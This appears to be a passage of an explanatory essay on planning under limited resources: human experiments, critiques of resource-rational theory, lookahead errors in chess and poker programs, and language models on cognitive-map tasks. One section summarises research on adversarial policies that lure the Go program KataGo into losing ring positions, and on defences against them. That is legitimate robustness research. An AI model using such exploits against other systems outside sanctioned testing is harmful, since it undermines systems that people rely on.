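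People relied more on model-free choice when planning was harder. They may have decided that the reward wasn't worth the effort, but they may also have tried to plan and failed. Working memory seems to limit planning in the two-step task. In a 2013 experiment that Kool and colleagues review, people showed almost no model-based choice on trials where they also had to remember two numbers and their sizes. Raising the stakes when planning is harder could help distinguish the two explanations, since extra money should increase planning only if people could have planned but chose not to.

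### Thinking time in online chess

Chess players face a more natural version of the problem. They have limited time for the whole game, so a minute spent on one move is unavailable for later ones, and a player who runs out of time loses. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) used more than 12 million games from the website Lichess to test whether players spend their time where it helps most.

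To estimate the benefit of thinking in each position, they used the chess program Stockfish:

1. Search to depth 1 and record the best move, which stands for what a player might choose at a glance.
2. Search to depth 15 and record the best move again.
3. Use the deeper search to compare how likely the player is to win after each move.

If both searches choose the same move, the benefit is zero. If the first search chooses a move with a 50% chance of winning and the second chooses one with a 65% chance, the benefit is 0.15.

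Players spent more time on positions where this benefit was greater, and the relationship was stronger among better players. It also became stronger when Russek and colleagues estimated the benefit using only information available to the player before the move. This makes sense because a player can't know in advance that a long search will reveal a better move, but can notice signs that it might.

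Russek and colleagues also estimated the cost of using up clock time. A simple model that compared this cost with the benefit of thinking longer reproduced the general pattern of thinking times. They don't claim that players consciously calculate either quantity. A player might slow down whenever several moves look equally good or a position seems confusing, and could often end up thinking longer where it helps. The model's fit supports the idea that players use their time sensibly, but it doesn't show how they decide how long to think.

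The effect of the clock is easier to see when different players face the same position. *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) compared about 12,000 moves from each of two common positions. Deeper search found no better move in one position but raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points in the other.

When players had more time for the game, they thought longer in both positions, but the increase was much greater in the position where thinking helped. Their moves also improved in that position, up to a point, and stayed about as good in the other. In four-in-a-row, players with more time did not play better.

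In the position where thinking helped, weaker players gained the most from extra time, while stronger players already chose good moves under the tightest time limits. This is compatible with Russek and colleagues' finding that stronger players match their time more closely to the benefit of thinking, because a player can be good at choosing when to think and still need less time to find a good move. But two positions are a small sample, and players choose their own time limits, so those who prefer slow games may differ in other ways from those who prefer fast ones.

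### Planning in an unpredictable environment

Unpredictability can also reduce the benefit of planning. *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* describes three experiments with 100 people each. Players moved down a triangle of treasure chests labelled with 1 to 9 points, going left or right at each step. The researchers made the game unpredictable in a different way in each experiment:

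- Some chests ignored their labels and gave a random number of points.
- Chests further down could change their values after each step.
- The game sometimes moved the player in the opposite direction to the one they chose.

The first kind of unpredictability has much the same effect on the benefit of planning as lowering the stakes. If a chest ignores its label with probability q, its expected value is

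(1 − q) × label + q × 5

because 5 is the average of the numbers from 1 to 9. When q is one half, a route whose labels add up to 10 points more than another's is worth only 5 points more on average. When q is 1, the labels are useless and planning gains nothing.

In all three experiments, people took less time before their first choice as the game became less predictable. A resource-rational planner should do the same. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and people might also have hurried because they found an uncontrollable game discouraging.

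The researchers then compared models of how people chose. In the best models, people looked only a limited number of rows ahead and treated the chests and moves as certain. As unpredictability increased, people in these models became less sensitive to differences in value between the routes, so their choices became more random, but they did not look fewer rows ahead.

Treating the labels as certain does no harm in the first experiment, since the route with the highest total is still the best. It can lead to worse choices in the other two. For example, a 9 several rows away may change before the player reaches it, so a smaller number nearby can be worth more.

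The lower sensitivity is weaker evidence of reduced effort than the shorter thinking times. In the first experiment, even a player who calculated every expected value correctly would respond less to the labels as they became less reliable.

### Learned rules and repetition

Calculating whether to plan also takes effort, so a person who did it would face the regress that Horvitz described. Kool and colleagues suggest that people avoid this by learning from experience how much reward planning and model-free choice each tend to bring in a task, with a built-in penalty for planning. People can then choose between the two methods by comparing two stored values.

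This is also a learned rule, but it depends on the task as well as the stakes. The 2017 experiments are evidence against the simpler rule that high stakes always call for planning. They don't rule out a more specific rule, such as "plan for large prizes when you can control where you go", which would have produced the same results because the two tasks differed in several ways. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues looked for this kind of learning by varying how useful each method was within a single task. They report that people's choice of method depended on how useful each one was.

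People may also repeat past actions, even ones that brought no particular reward. In *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people to make four moves on a grid within six seconds and finish as close as possible to a target number of points. The screen always marked one default sequence of moves, which was among the best options on about 44% of trials. On the rest, people could do better by searching for a different sequence.

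A combination of seeking reward and repeating earlier sequences best explained people's choices. People varied considerably in how strongly they tended to repeat. Legler and colleagues designed the task to encourage repetition, with a tight deadline and an occasional bonus for using the default, so the tendency may be weaker elsewhere.

People who repeat their earlier choices could look as if they had decided that planning wasn't worth the effort, when they had never considered it. Repetition is a less likely explanation for the effect of stakes in the redesigned two-step task, because the model in the 2017 experiments included separate terms for repeating the last ship and the last key press, and neither changed significantly with the stakes.

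### When higher stakes do not remove a bias

Extra effort doesn't necessarily correct an error. In *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases*, Algermissen and den Ouden studied a bias that makes people more likely to act when they might be rewarded and less likely to act when they might be punished. Their 55 participants had to learn whether to press a key or do nothing in response to different cues. The bias favored the right response to some cues and the wrong response to others.

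The researchers compared stakes of 10 and 50 points in this preregistered experiment to see whether higher stakes would strengthen the bias or motivate people to control it when it led to mistakes. People responded more slowly when the stakes were high but were no better at overcoming the bias. An experiment of this size could miss a small improvement, but the result shows why longer response times alone are poor evidence of better decisions.

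Raising the stakes could help show whether pruning is a Pavlovian reflex, as Huys and colleagues think. If they are right, multiplying all the payoffs might make people spend longer on a plan without making them more willing to look beyond a large loss. If people instead prune because further search seems too much effort, higher stakes should make them search further. The six-box experiment did not test this, because only the large loss varied in size.

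## Does calling a shortcut resource-rational explain it?

A researcher who can freely adjust the assumed effort of thinking can describe almost any behaviour as the best use of limited resources. For example, if higher stakes left people's pruning unchanged, a defender of resource-rational analysis could still argue that looking past a large loss takes more effort than anyone had assumed. Critics raised this objection and many others in the commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths' paper in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They also asked what process finds the best strategy, whether any process could, and whether "best" is the right standard.

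### Choosing the costs to fit the behaviour

When people don't behave as a resource-rational model predicts, Lieder and Griffiths tell researchers to revise the mental operations and costs they assumed. The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev objects that in most experiments, a researcher who keeps revising will find some assumptions that make people look nearly rational. For example, people often give too little weight to probabilities they are told. They may be choosing as well as possible with a distorted sense of probability, or choosing badly with a more accurate one.

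Adam Sanborn and colleagues describe three explanations for the same errors in judging how likely a combination of events is. People may average the separate probabilities, which works well when the information is noisy. They may represent the events in a way borrowed from quantum theory, which takes up less mental capacity. Or they may imagine only a few examples, because each one takes time. Each explanation is resource-rational under its own assumed limit, so we can't choose between them on that basis alone.

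The same problem can arise with pruning. Suppose a volunteer stops at a large loss when one more step of search would gain 10 pence on average. A researcher can call this optimal by setting the cost of a step above 10 pence. But if the volunteer also searches past a small loss to gain 4 pence on average, the cost must be below 4 pence, so no single cost fits both choices. The researcher could add a special cost for thinking about large losses, but this would just restate that people avoid thinking about them.

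The best reply is to fix the value of the computational cost in one setting and use it to predict behaviour in another. Lieder and Griffiths recommend measuring limits such as memory and processing speed independently. Where that is impossible, they would judge a model by whether it predicts things it was not designed to explain.

In one example, people chose between bets on the colour of a ball, with payoffs that stayed hidden until people clicked on them. When little was at stake and one colour was much more likely than the rest, the calculated best strategy was to check only the payoffs for that colour and take the first one that was high enough. Researchers had not described this strategy before, and in a later experiment people used it specifically in the kind of problem it suited. This is much better evidence than fitting a cost of computation to choices that researchers had already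 seen.

The theory can also show that people's behavior is suboptimal. When people earn more for judging quickly and accurately which way most of the dots in a moving display are going, they gather more evidence than would maximize their earnings.

Such tests are still uncommon. Rahnev notes that very few papers use models with nothing left to adjust, and the preference for forward search in the clicking experiments is one adjustment that still needs an independent explanation. Christopher Bates and colleagues would limit this freedom to adjust models by using one measure of capacity, based on information theory, for every kind of thinking. Richard Lewis and Andrew Howes point out that time needs no separate cost, because a slow thinker already loses rewards in the world. They think mental effort beyond time is what needs a proper theory. The flexibility objection is therefore serious for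 any model whose costs are estimated from the choices it is supposed to explain, but it doesn't defeat the approach as a whole.

### What chooses the strategy?

If people calculated how much to plan, they would face Horvitz's endless regress of reasoning about reasoning. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people rarely make this calculation. They contrast their theory with the economist George Stigler's account of shopping, in which a buyer weighs the time spent comparing prices against the money saved. They argue that evolution, childhood development and learning have already given people a good rule for most decisions, so people only have to apply it.

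In the notation used earlier for scoring a planning strategy, their standard is

best strategy = argmax over h of Σ P(E | i) × RR(h, E)

RR(h, E) is the expected reward from strategy h in environment E, minus the cost of thinking. The information i is what evolution and experience have supplied about the environments a person is likely to face. The best strategy therefore only has to do well on average across those environments.

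Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford object that calling a shortcut resource-rational doesn't explain how evolution and learning find it. A learner has limited experience of an environment, which may also change, and this could permanently limit how good the shortcut becomes. Kimele Persaud and colleagues give the example of a child who adopts a narrow way of searching because of poor working memory. The child's memory later improves, but it is unclear what would prompt the child to switch to a better method.

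Lieder and Griffiths accept that people may need heuristics for choosing heuristics. They also accept that adaptation may not find the best strategy when many strategies work about equally well, or when mistakes have little effect on a person's life.

Their reply stops the regress but weakens the theory's prediction. We should expect people to use whatever strategy evolution and learning can reach, which may be much worse than the best one. In the experiments on learning how much to plan, the best-fitting model for about a third of people was one without learning. Explaining a shortcut therefore requires an account of how people came to use it, as well as a calculation showing that it is a good one.

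### Can anything find the best strategy?

Finding the best strategy may also be too hard for evolution and learning. Lieder and Griffiths agree that choosing the best way to decide is even less tractable than making the best decision. They also cite the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij's point that exact solutions to the problems people supposedly solve are often intractable. Rahnev adds that researchers can't calculate the true optimum either, because the formula above covers every environment that has shaped a person, including those of their ancestors.

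A person can behave nearly optimally without calculating the optimum, just as a soap film settles into a shape with a very small area without any calculation. Evolution or learning could produce a planner that behaves as if it had solved a problem it never considered. "As if" explanations, which treat people as though they had solved the problem, can predict behaviour well, but they leave out the mental process. Lieder and Griffiths want to discover that process, but they concede that at worst their approach might produce only slightly more realistic "as if" explanations.

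This distinction doesn't fully answer the objection. Evolution and learning also proceed in steps, so a problem with no fast solution is still hard for them, even if nobody is consciously trying to solve it. They only need to get close to the optimum, but even that can be intractable.

Suppose an investor can buy a firm's shares or stay out. Buying is worth 10 if the firm is sound and 2 if it is failing, while staying out is worth 4 if the firm is sound and 8 if it is failing. Always staying out guarantees at least 40% of the best expected payoff, while always buying guarantees only 25%. By Liu's theorem, if P ≠ NP, no fast deterministic rule can guarantee more than 40% for every signal and every process that might generate it, even if there are only two possible signals.

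But people don't have to deal with every possible process, so Liu's result leaves room for shortcuts that suit particular environments.

Researchers can avoid the problem in the laboratory by using tasks small enough for them to calculate or closely approximate the optimum. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that their methods for discovering good strategies have only been applied to simple tasks with a fully known structure. These tasks can show how far people fall short of the optimum in the laboratory, but not in everyday life.

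### Is optimality the right standard?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that heuristics succeed by exploiting the structure of the environments where people use them, a view known as ecological rationality. If so, a shortcut doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy to save effort. Suppose someone has visited a shop five times and wants to predict how long the queue will be on the next visit. A formula with many adjustable weights could match all five past queues by fitting accidental features of those visits, while a rule based only on the time of day might predict the next queue better. The simple rule would then be the better choice even if thinking took no effort.

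Calculating an optimum also requires a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. Harald Atmanspacher and colleagues point out that people choosing a job, a house or a spouse have no probabilities they can trust. A buyer may not know how much an $800 difference matters on a $250,000 house but still know that $900,000 is too much. The researchers argue that we should define rationality by how people act on such vague information.

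Lieder and Griffiths can answer the first point within their own theory. They agree that simple heuristics can outperform complicated methods, and their formula can rank a simple rule best because it takes limited information into account. The strategy for betting on coloured balls combines Simon's satisficing with Take-The-Best, a heuristic from Gigerenzer's research that relies on the most important piece of information. Unlike a list of useful heuristics, the calculation also showed when people should use this combination.

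Defenders of resource rationality have a weaker answer to the objection that people often have only vague information. Averaging over possible environments still requires probabilities for those environments, and someone choosing a spouse may have no sensible way to assign them. Ecological rationality seems more realistic for such choices, but it can also be too flexible, because a researcher can see people use a heuristic and then look for an environment that suits it.

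Lieder and Griffiths face the same difficulty when they discuss memory. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus ask why people can recognize hundreds of schoolmates after decades but forget where they parked three hours ago. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that human memory may suit the environments in which people evolved. Their suggestion is plausible, but it needs evidence about those environments that doesn't come from the memory failures.

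In *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, Colombo (2020) accepts resource-rationality as a method for studying the mind but questions whether it shows how people ought to think. One argument for expected-utility maximization is that people with inconsistent beliefs will accept sets of bets that are certain to lose money. Colombo doubts that such arguments also support resource-rationality. If the standard is instead meant to help people survive and reproduce, researchers need to show that it does.

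Lieder and Griffiths reply to their critics that they never set out to prove people rational. However, they also propose redefining a cognitive bias as a violation of resource-rationality, which makes resource-rationality a standard for judging people. They would still need to say why people should meet that standard and how closely.

### Pruning as a test case

Davis and Marcus argue that everyday errors contradict the theory, citing people who died taking selfies and parachutists who forgot to pull their ripcords. Lieder and Griffiths respond that we should judge a mental process by its average results across the situations it is adapted to. They could defend pruning after large losses in the same way, although people in the six-box task kept pruning when it lost them money.

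Suppose that, in nine situations out of ten, dropping a branch after a large loss saves effort worth 3 points and misses rewards worth 1 point. In the tenth, it saves the same effort but misses 15 points. Compared with always searching further, always pruning gains

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 12 = 0.6 points

on average. Pruning only in the first nine situations would gain 1.8 points, minus the effort of telling the situations apart. Always pruning is therefore the best of these policies if that effort costs more than 1.2 points per decision.

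Telling them apart may not have been so hard in the six-box task. Volunteers knew the map and had many chances to see a large gain follow a large loss, but a single session may be too short to change a habit that has worked for years.

Even if pruning is a reflex, as Huys and colleagues think, evolution might have produced it because pruning is beneficial on average. But it could also be a side effect of something else. Signs of danger can interrupt an animal's unrelated movements, and Huys and colleagues suggest that losses interrupt thought in a similar way. A reflex that evolved to stop movement might never have been useful for planning.

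New experiments could help separate the explanations:

| Test | People weigh each search against its cost | Pruning is a learned habit | Pruning is an inherited reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the cost of search where there are no large losses, then use it to predict pruning | The prediction is accurate | People may prune more or less than predicted | People may prune more or less than predicted |
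| Make large gains follow large losses over many sessions | Pruning falls once people know the new pattern | Pruning falls gradually | Pruning changes little |

The evidence, including the errors on two-move problems, favours habit or reflex over careful weighing, but only moderately, because the six-box experiment is limited.

None of this shows whether pruning is worthwhile on average. To find out, researchers would need to record how often large losses lead to larger gains in everyday decisions, and separately measure the effort of looking further. If pruning did worse than a simple alternative that people could easily use, that would be evidence against calling it resource-rational in modern life. A defender could still say that it was worthwhile for our ancestors, but would then need independent evidence of the choices those ancestors faced.

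## When does limited lookahead cause errors that others can exploit?

A shortcut can be worthwhile on average and still fail badly in some situations. Those situations may be too rare to matter if they come up only by chance, but an opponent who knows about them can create them on purpose. Game programs provide the clearest examples because researchers can rerun a decision with more search and see whether the mistake disappears.

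### The horizon effect

In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) described an error he called the horizon effect. A program that faces an unavoidable loss can play moves that delay it past the last ply the program examines. The program then no longer counts the loss, although it is still coming, and the delaying moves usually worsen the program's position.

Suppose the opponent is about to capture a trapped bishop, worth 3 points. The program can make a quiet move and lose the bishop, or it can push a pawn to attack a knight, also worth 3. If the opponent takes the bishop anyway, the program takes the knight and comes out even. If the opponent takes the pawn instead, the program has lost 1 point and the bishop is still trapped.

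| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Score after three plies | Score after five plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | Takes the bishop | −3 | −3 |
| Pawn push | Takes the bishop, loses the knight | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn push | Takes the pawn | −1 | −4 |

The opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the program, so a three-ply search scores the pawn push at −1 and a five-ply search scores it at −4. The three-ply program therefore pushes the pawn, while the five-ply program gives up the bishop.

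After losing the pawn, the three-ply program searches again. A quiet move now leaves it at −4, but attacking with another pawn seems to leave it at −2, so it gives up a second pawn. If it can do this three times, it ends up 6 points behind instead of 3. Some early chess programs made delaying moves like these five or six times in a row and turned a good position into a hopeless one.

A program can also take an advantage too early because a larger one is too many moves ahead for its search to find. For example, it may advance a pawn that the opponent can stop by giving up a knight, when two preparatory moves would have guaranteed a new queen.

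### Searching unsettled positions further

The usual remedy is quiescence search. When the normal search reaches its limit, the program keeps examining captures until none would change the balance much, then applies its evaluation function. Suppose the program's queen has just taken a protected knight. Counting pieces then would put the program 3 points ahead, but the opponent can take the queen, worth 9, and leave the program 6 points behind. In the bishop example above, quiescence search would continue past the third ply and find that the opponent can still take the bishop.

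Extending the search only through captures doesn't help when the threat begins with a quiet move. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells an example from Berliner's doctoral thesis, in which black pawns are about to trap a white bishop and a three-ply program looks for a way out. Black has to advance a pawn before capturing the bishop, so a search limited to captures misses the threat.

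Programmers also extend the search selectively, for example after a check or along a line that has just become the best one. Two extra plies can expose a threat that takes one move to carry out but can miss one that takes two. Extending every line that contains a possible threat would bring back the enormous tree that the depth limit was meant to avoid. In a 1992 article quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, Marsland still described delaying moves as an unresolved defect of chess programs.

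### When deeper search makes decisions worse

A planner that searches k steps ahead and then relies on stored values can lose at most 2 × γ^k × e, where γ is the discount factor for later rewards and e is the largest error in the stored values. This limit shrinks with depth only if later rewards count for less. In chess, a win is worth the same whenever it comes, so γ is 1 and searching deeper doesn't lower the limit. Deeper search can even make decisions worse, which researchers call game-tree pathology or lookahead pathology.

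For example, suppose every position has ten moves, and a player in a winning position has exactly one move that keeps the win. The evaluation function labels each position as won or lost for the planner and is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The planner is about to move and has to judge whether its position is won.

| Method | Chance that a won position looks won | Chance that a lost position looks won |
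|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the position directly | 90% | 10% |
| Search two plies, one winning move per won position | 54% | 33% |
| Search two plies, all moves lead to the same result | 99% | Almost 0% |

In the second row, searching makes the planner much worse at telling won positions from lost ones. In a lost position, each of the planner's ten moves allows the opponent one winning reply. If the evaluation function misjudges that reply and is right about the other nine replies, the planner's move looks like a win. Each move has about a 4% chance of being misjudged this way, so the chance that at least one of the ten is misjudged is about 33%.

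The last row is an extreme case in which neither player can make a mistake. In that case, a losing move looks good only if the evaluation function misjudges all ten replies. Real games lie between these cases, but the comparison shows why it helps if nearby positions have similar values.

*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) studied which features of a game cause lookahead pathology. According to the summary in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022), pathology is worst when there are many moves per position, nearby positions have unrelated values, and the evaluation function has few possible values. Chess programs benefit from fine-grained evaluation functions and from the similarity of positions one move apart.

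Judea Pearl suggested that checkmates and other early endings may also keep deeper search from making play worse in real games, because a deeper search finds more positions whose values are exact. Abramson (1985), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested a related idea on an artificial game. Two players take turns cutting up a board of random 1s and 0s and keeping one piece, until a single square decides the winner. The number of 1s is a fairly accurate guide to who will win, but with some board sizes, programs that used it did worse when they searched deeper. When Abramson added a check for patterns that guarantee a win, such as a complete row of 1s, searching deeper no longer made play worse in any case tested.

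Even in chess, looking further ahead can sometimes lead to worse decisions. Nau and colleagues found such cases in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which one person slides numbered tiles into order. *Thinking Too Much* describes the same problem in route-finding programs, where it has practical consequences.

Many newer programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which adds one position to the tree at a time. To decide where to look next, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest

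average value + c × √(log n(parent) / n(child))

where n is the number of times the search has visited a position. The second term favours moves that the search has seldom tried, and c sets how strongly. The program evaluates the new position and includes the result in the average of every position on the way to it.

Nguyen and Ramanujan tested this method on artificial games with different critical rates. In a winning position, one move always keeps the win, and the critical rate is the chance that any other move throws it away. For each setting, they generated 500 games and let the program search between 10 and 100,000 positions. With a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions under every setting they tried. With a rate of 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves per position and c was large, and with a rate of 0.5 it almost disappeared.

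Averaging helps explain this. With two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, the share of positions that are won is 100 percentage points higher immediately after a good first move than after a bad one. The gap falls to 50 points one ply later and to only about 0.1 after ten plies. Even if a search evaluates every position perfectly, spreading its visits widely makes it average positions that are won almost equally often after either move.

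In 40–50% of the chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, the estimated critical rate was above 0.9. They leave open whether searching deeper makes Monte Carlo tree search choose worse moves in real games. Chess programs have generally become stronger by searching deeper, which suggests that this problem is uncommon or that other features of chess make up for it.

### Playing against someone who looks only a little way ahead

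In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, researchers can measure how far a strategy is open to attack:

exploitability = opponent's best average payoff against the strategy − opponent's payoff under perfect play

For example, perfect play in rock-paper-scissors gives each side an average score of 0. If someone plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. The strategy's exploitability is therefore 0.25 points per round.

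In *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kroer and Sandholm (2020) calculated the best way to play against someone with limited lookahead in two very small poker games. The limited player chose the action with the best expected evaluation one or two levels down the game tree. The other player knew this evaluation function and planned for the whole game.

The limited player's evaluations came from a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In the three-card game, a rational player who moved first could exploit an opponent who looked one level ahead, even though the evaluations had no added errors. Against an opponent who looked two levels ahead, the rational player got only the game's normal value. When Kroer and Sandholm added random errors to the evaluations, the rational player's gains rose steadily at both depths.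 Limited depth therefore caused the opponent's loss when there were no added errors, and poor evaluation caused the further losses at both depths.

The results for the larger game, which used two kings and two jacks, are less clear. The 2015 version of *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* reports that looking two levels ahead was worse for the limited player than looking one level ahead. The 2020 version reports that it was better when the errors were small and made little difference when they were larger, so this game is poor evidence for pathology.

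Exact equilibrium values can also mislead a player. Suppose the players never reach a certain branch of the game in equilibrium, and the equilibrium strategy happens to have the rational player giving away 100 points there. The limited player's evaluation function then rates that branch highly. The rational player can lead the limited player into it and then win 100 points instead of giving them away. The 2015 paper shows that a similar trap exists for any finite depth of lookahead.

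Finding the best way to exploit someone also takes a lot of computation. Kroer and Sandholm proved that the problem is NP-hard if the limited player looks at least two levels ahead. Their method solved most versions of the larger game, with 199 positions in its tree, in under two seconds, but failed to solve a poker game with 1,935 positions within two hours.

In larger games, the exploiter also has to limit its search. Earlier methods assumed that the opponent would play perfectly beyond the search limit, so they missed mistakes the opponent would make there. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, instead used a model of the opponent's strategy beyond that limit. In poker and Battleship, this more than doubled the gains against opponents who made their mistakes late. The method also allows for some chance that the opponent differs from the model, so that the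 exploiter doesn't become easy to exploit.

Limited lookahead doesn't have to make a player so easy to exploit. In *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Sandholm and Amos built a poker program that lets its simulated opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game whenever the search stops, so the program can't rely on the opponent continuing in one convenient way. It beat two earlier top programs while running on a four-core processor.

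### Slow plans against chess programs

When chess programs were strong but still beatable, some people tried to win by slowly building up a small advantage. A program that searches 10 plies ahead won't respond to a plan whose benefit appears after 16 unless its evaluation function detects early signs of it. Players also kept positions complicated, since having more legal moves makes a deep search take longer.

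It is unclear how well these tactics worked. Garry Kasparov chose unusual openings against IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 to keep it from using its stored opening moves, but this backfired and he lost the match. Short traps were useless against programs that examined every nearby reply, but are more promising against Monte Carlo tree search, which can miss a single important reply because it samples moves selectively.

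### Beating Go programs stronger than any human

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes a much more reliable attack on KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than people. The researchers trained another program specifically to beat KataGo. This attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo does not defend until it is too late to stop the capture.

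According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search. It won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and it could still win when KataGo searched 10 million. But amateurs can beat the attacker, so it is not a strong Go player in general.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was already in place, because KataGo's developers had added examples of the ring attack to its training. For the second, the researchers alternated between training attackers and training KataGo against them for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. They then trained new attackers against each version. Only the 27% result in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*.

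| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same program and attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same program, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Same program and separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
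| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 64 positions per move. The defences worked well against attacks that the program had trained on and increased the computation needed for new ones, but none stopped a newly trained attacker. Tseng and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version published in April 2025. The separately trained attacker in the table used less than 5% as much computation as the program it attacked. KataGo's developers added support for transformers in 2026, but the vision transformer's losses give little reason to expect this change alone to solve the problem.

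More search often reduced the attackers' success, so the losses depend partly on how much KataGo searches. But the main fault seems to be that it misjudges ring-shaped groups. Even on an 11-by-11 board, much smaller than the standard 19-by-19, the vision transformer misjudged ring positions that people find easy to handle. The network's evaluations also guide the search, so if it wrongly treats a ring as safe, the program may spend little time on the moves that would reveal the danger, and searching more positions would not guarantee finding the right line. With the trapped bishop, by contrast, two more plies or a better evaluation of the final position would have been enough.

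### Do people make the same errors?

Economists have tested lookahead with games that players can solve by backward induction, which means working out the last move first and then each earlier one. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass. In one version that McKelvey and Palfrey used in 1992, the payoffs were:

| Game ends when | First player gets | Second player gets |
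|---|---|---|
| First player takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Second player takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| First player takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Second player takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

At the last move, the second player earns more by taking, so the first player should take at move 3. By the same reasoning, the second player should take at move 2, and the first player at move 1. Across several versions of the game, people took at the first move in only 37 of 662 games.

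Passing at the first move isn't good evidence that first players failed to look ahead, because passing was profitable. A first player who passes and plans to take at move 3 earns more on average than the $0.40 from taking at once if the second player passes more than one time in seven. Second players passed more than half the time.

Johnson, Camerer and colleagues tested lookahead more directly in 2002 by recording which amounts people uncovered on a screen during a three-round bargaining game. People mostly looked at the current round and sometimes never checked the later ones, which they needed for backward induction. Many made offers far from the backward-induction solution even when their opponents were computers programmed to play it. After a short lesson in backward induction, people's offers came close to the solution, so they could do the calculation but hadn't thought to try it.

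People also miss threats in board games, such as wins for O in k-in-a-row. These threats were only one move away, so the players had looked in the wrong place rather than stopped searching too soon. KataGo's losses are similar in this respect, although people judge the ring positions much more easily than KataGo does.

### Losing to chance, to an opponent or to contradictory preferences

Suppose a program misjudges one position in a thousand, and each mistake loses it 100 points. If positions come up at random, it loses an average of 0.1 points per position to these mistakes. But an opponent who can steer every game into one of the bad positions gains 100 points each time. So even excellent average results, like KataGo's, don't show how a program will do against someone who looks for its mistakes.

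Someone with contradictory preferences can lose money without misjudging anything, by paying for a series of trades that leaves them with what they started with. KataGo's only goal is to win, which involves no such contradiction, and it would avoid the loss if it evaluated the ring of stones more accurately.

The program with the trapped bishop looks more like that trader, because it gives up one pawn after another and loses the bishop anyway. But it makes each sacrifice because its search stops too early. If it searched the whole sequence at the start, it would give up the bishop and keep the pawns.

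## How do language models perform on planning tasks taken from psychology?

KataGo's programmers gave it a search procedure, but a language model has none built in. It is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), so any planning it does has to come from its training. Researchers can study that planning by giving language models tasks that psychologists designed for people.

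### Cognitive maps

An animal that has explored a maze can take a route it has never taken before. Psychologists have long proposed that animals do this with a cognitive map, an internal representation of how places are connected. People seem to use similar maps for other relationships, such as those in a family.

*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 1, using prompts based on human experiments that did not appear in the models' training data. The models solved some problems with simple layouts, but on others they invented impossible routes or went round in loops. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models had no ready-made ability to plan, perhaps because they did not understand how the places were connected. The study did not establish whether the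 models lacked a cognitive map or had one and failed to use it. These models are now more than three years old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, looked for maps inside newer models. They gave 11 models short texts about families, ages or biological interactions, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", then asked about a relationship that the text implied but did not state. The models had about 600 million to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Those with more than about ten billion usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

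Qin and colleagues changed the models' internal states to find out how the models stored these relationships. The models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and update the list in a series of layers. The researchers recorded these lists while a model read two texts, moved some of the lists from one text to the other, and then asked the model a question.

In one test, the second text was about Daisy, her daughter Eve and her granddaughter Fiona. The researchers replaced the numbers for the first "Beth" with those for "Eve". The model then treated Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as her daughter, which put Eve in Beth's place in the family. If the numbers for Eve had included the fact that Daisy was her mother, the model should still have treated Daisy as her mother. The result suggests that the model represented the structure of the family separately from the names.

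Another test examined when the model combines the relationships. In one text, Beth is Alice's daughter, and in the other she is Alice's mother. Both texts add that Beth has a daughter, Carol, so Carol is Alice's granddaughter in the first text and her sister in the second. The researchers replaced the model's numbers for the part about Carol in the first text with those from the second. The model should then have answered "sister" if it had already worked out how Carol was related to Alice, and "granddaughter" if it had stored only the link between Beth and Carol.

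The answers mostly matched the second prediction, so the models seem to store links between pairs and combine them when a question requires it. There were exceptions, especially with family trees, where some answers moved towards those expected from a map worked out in advance.

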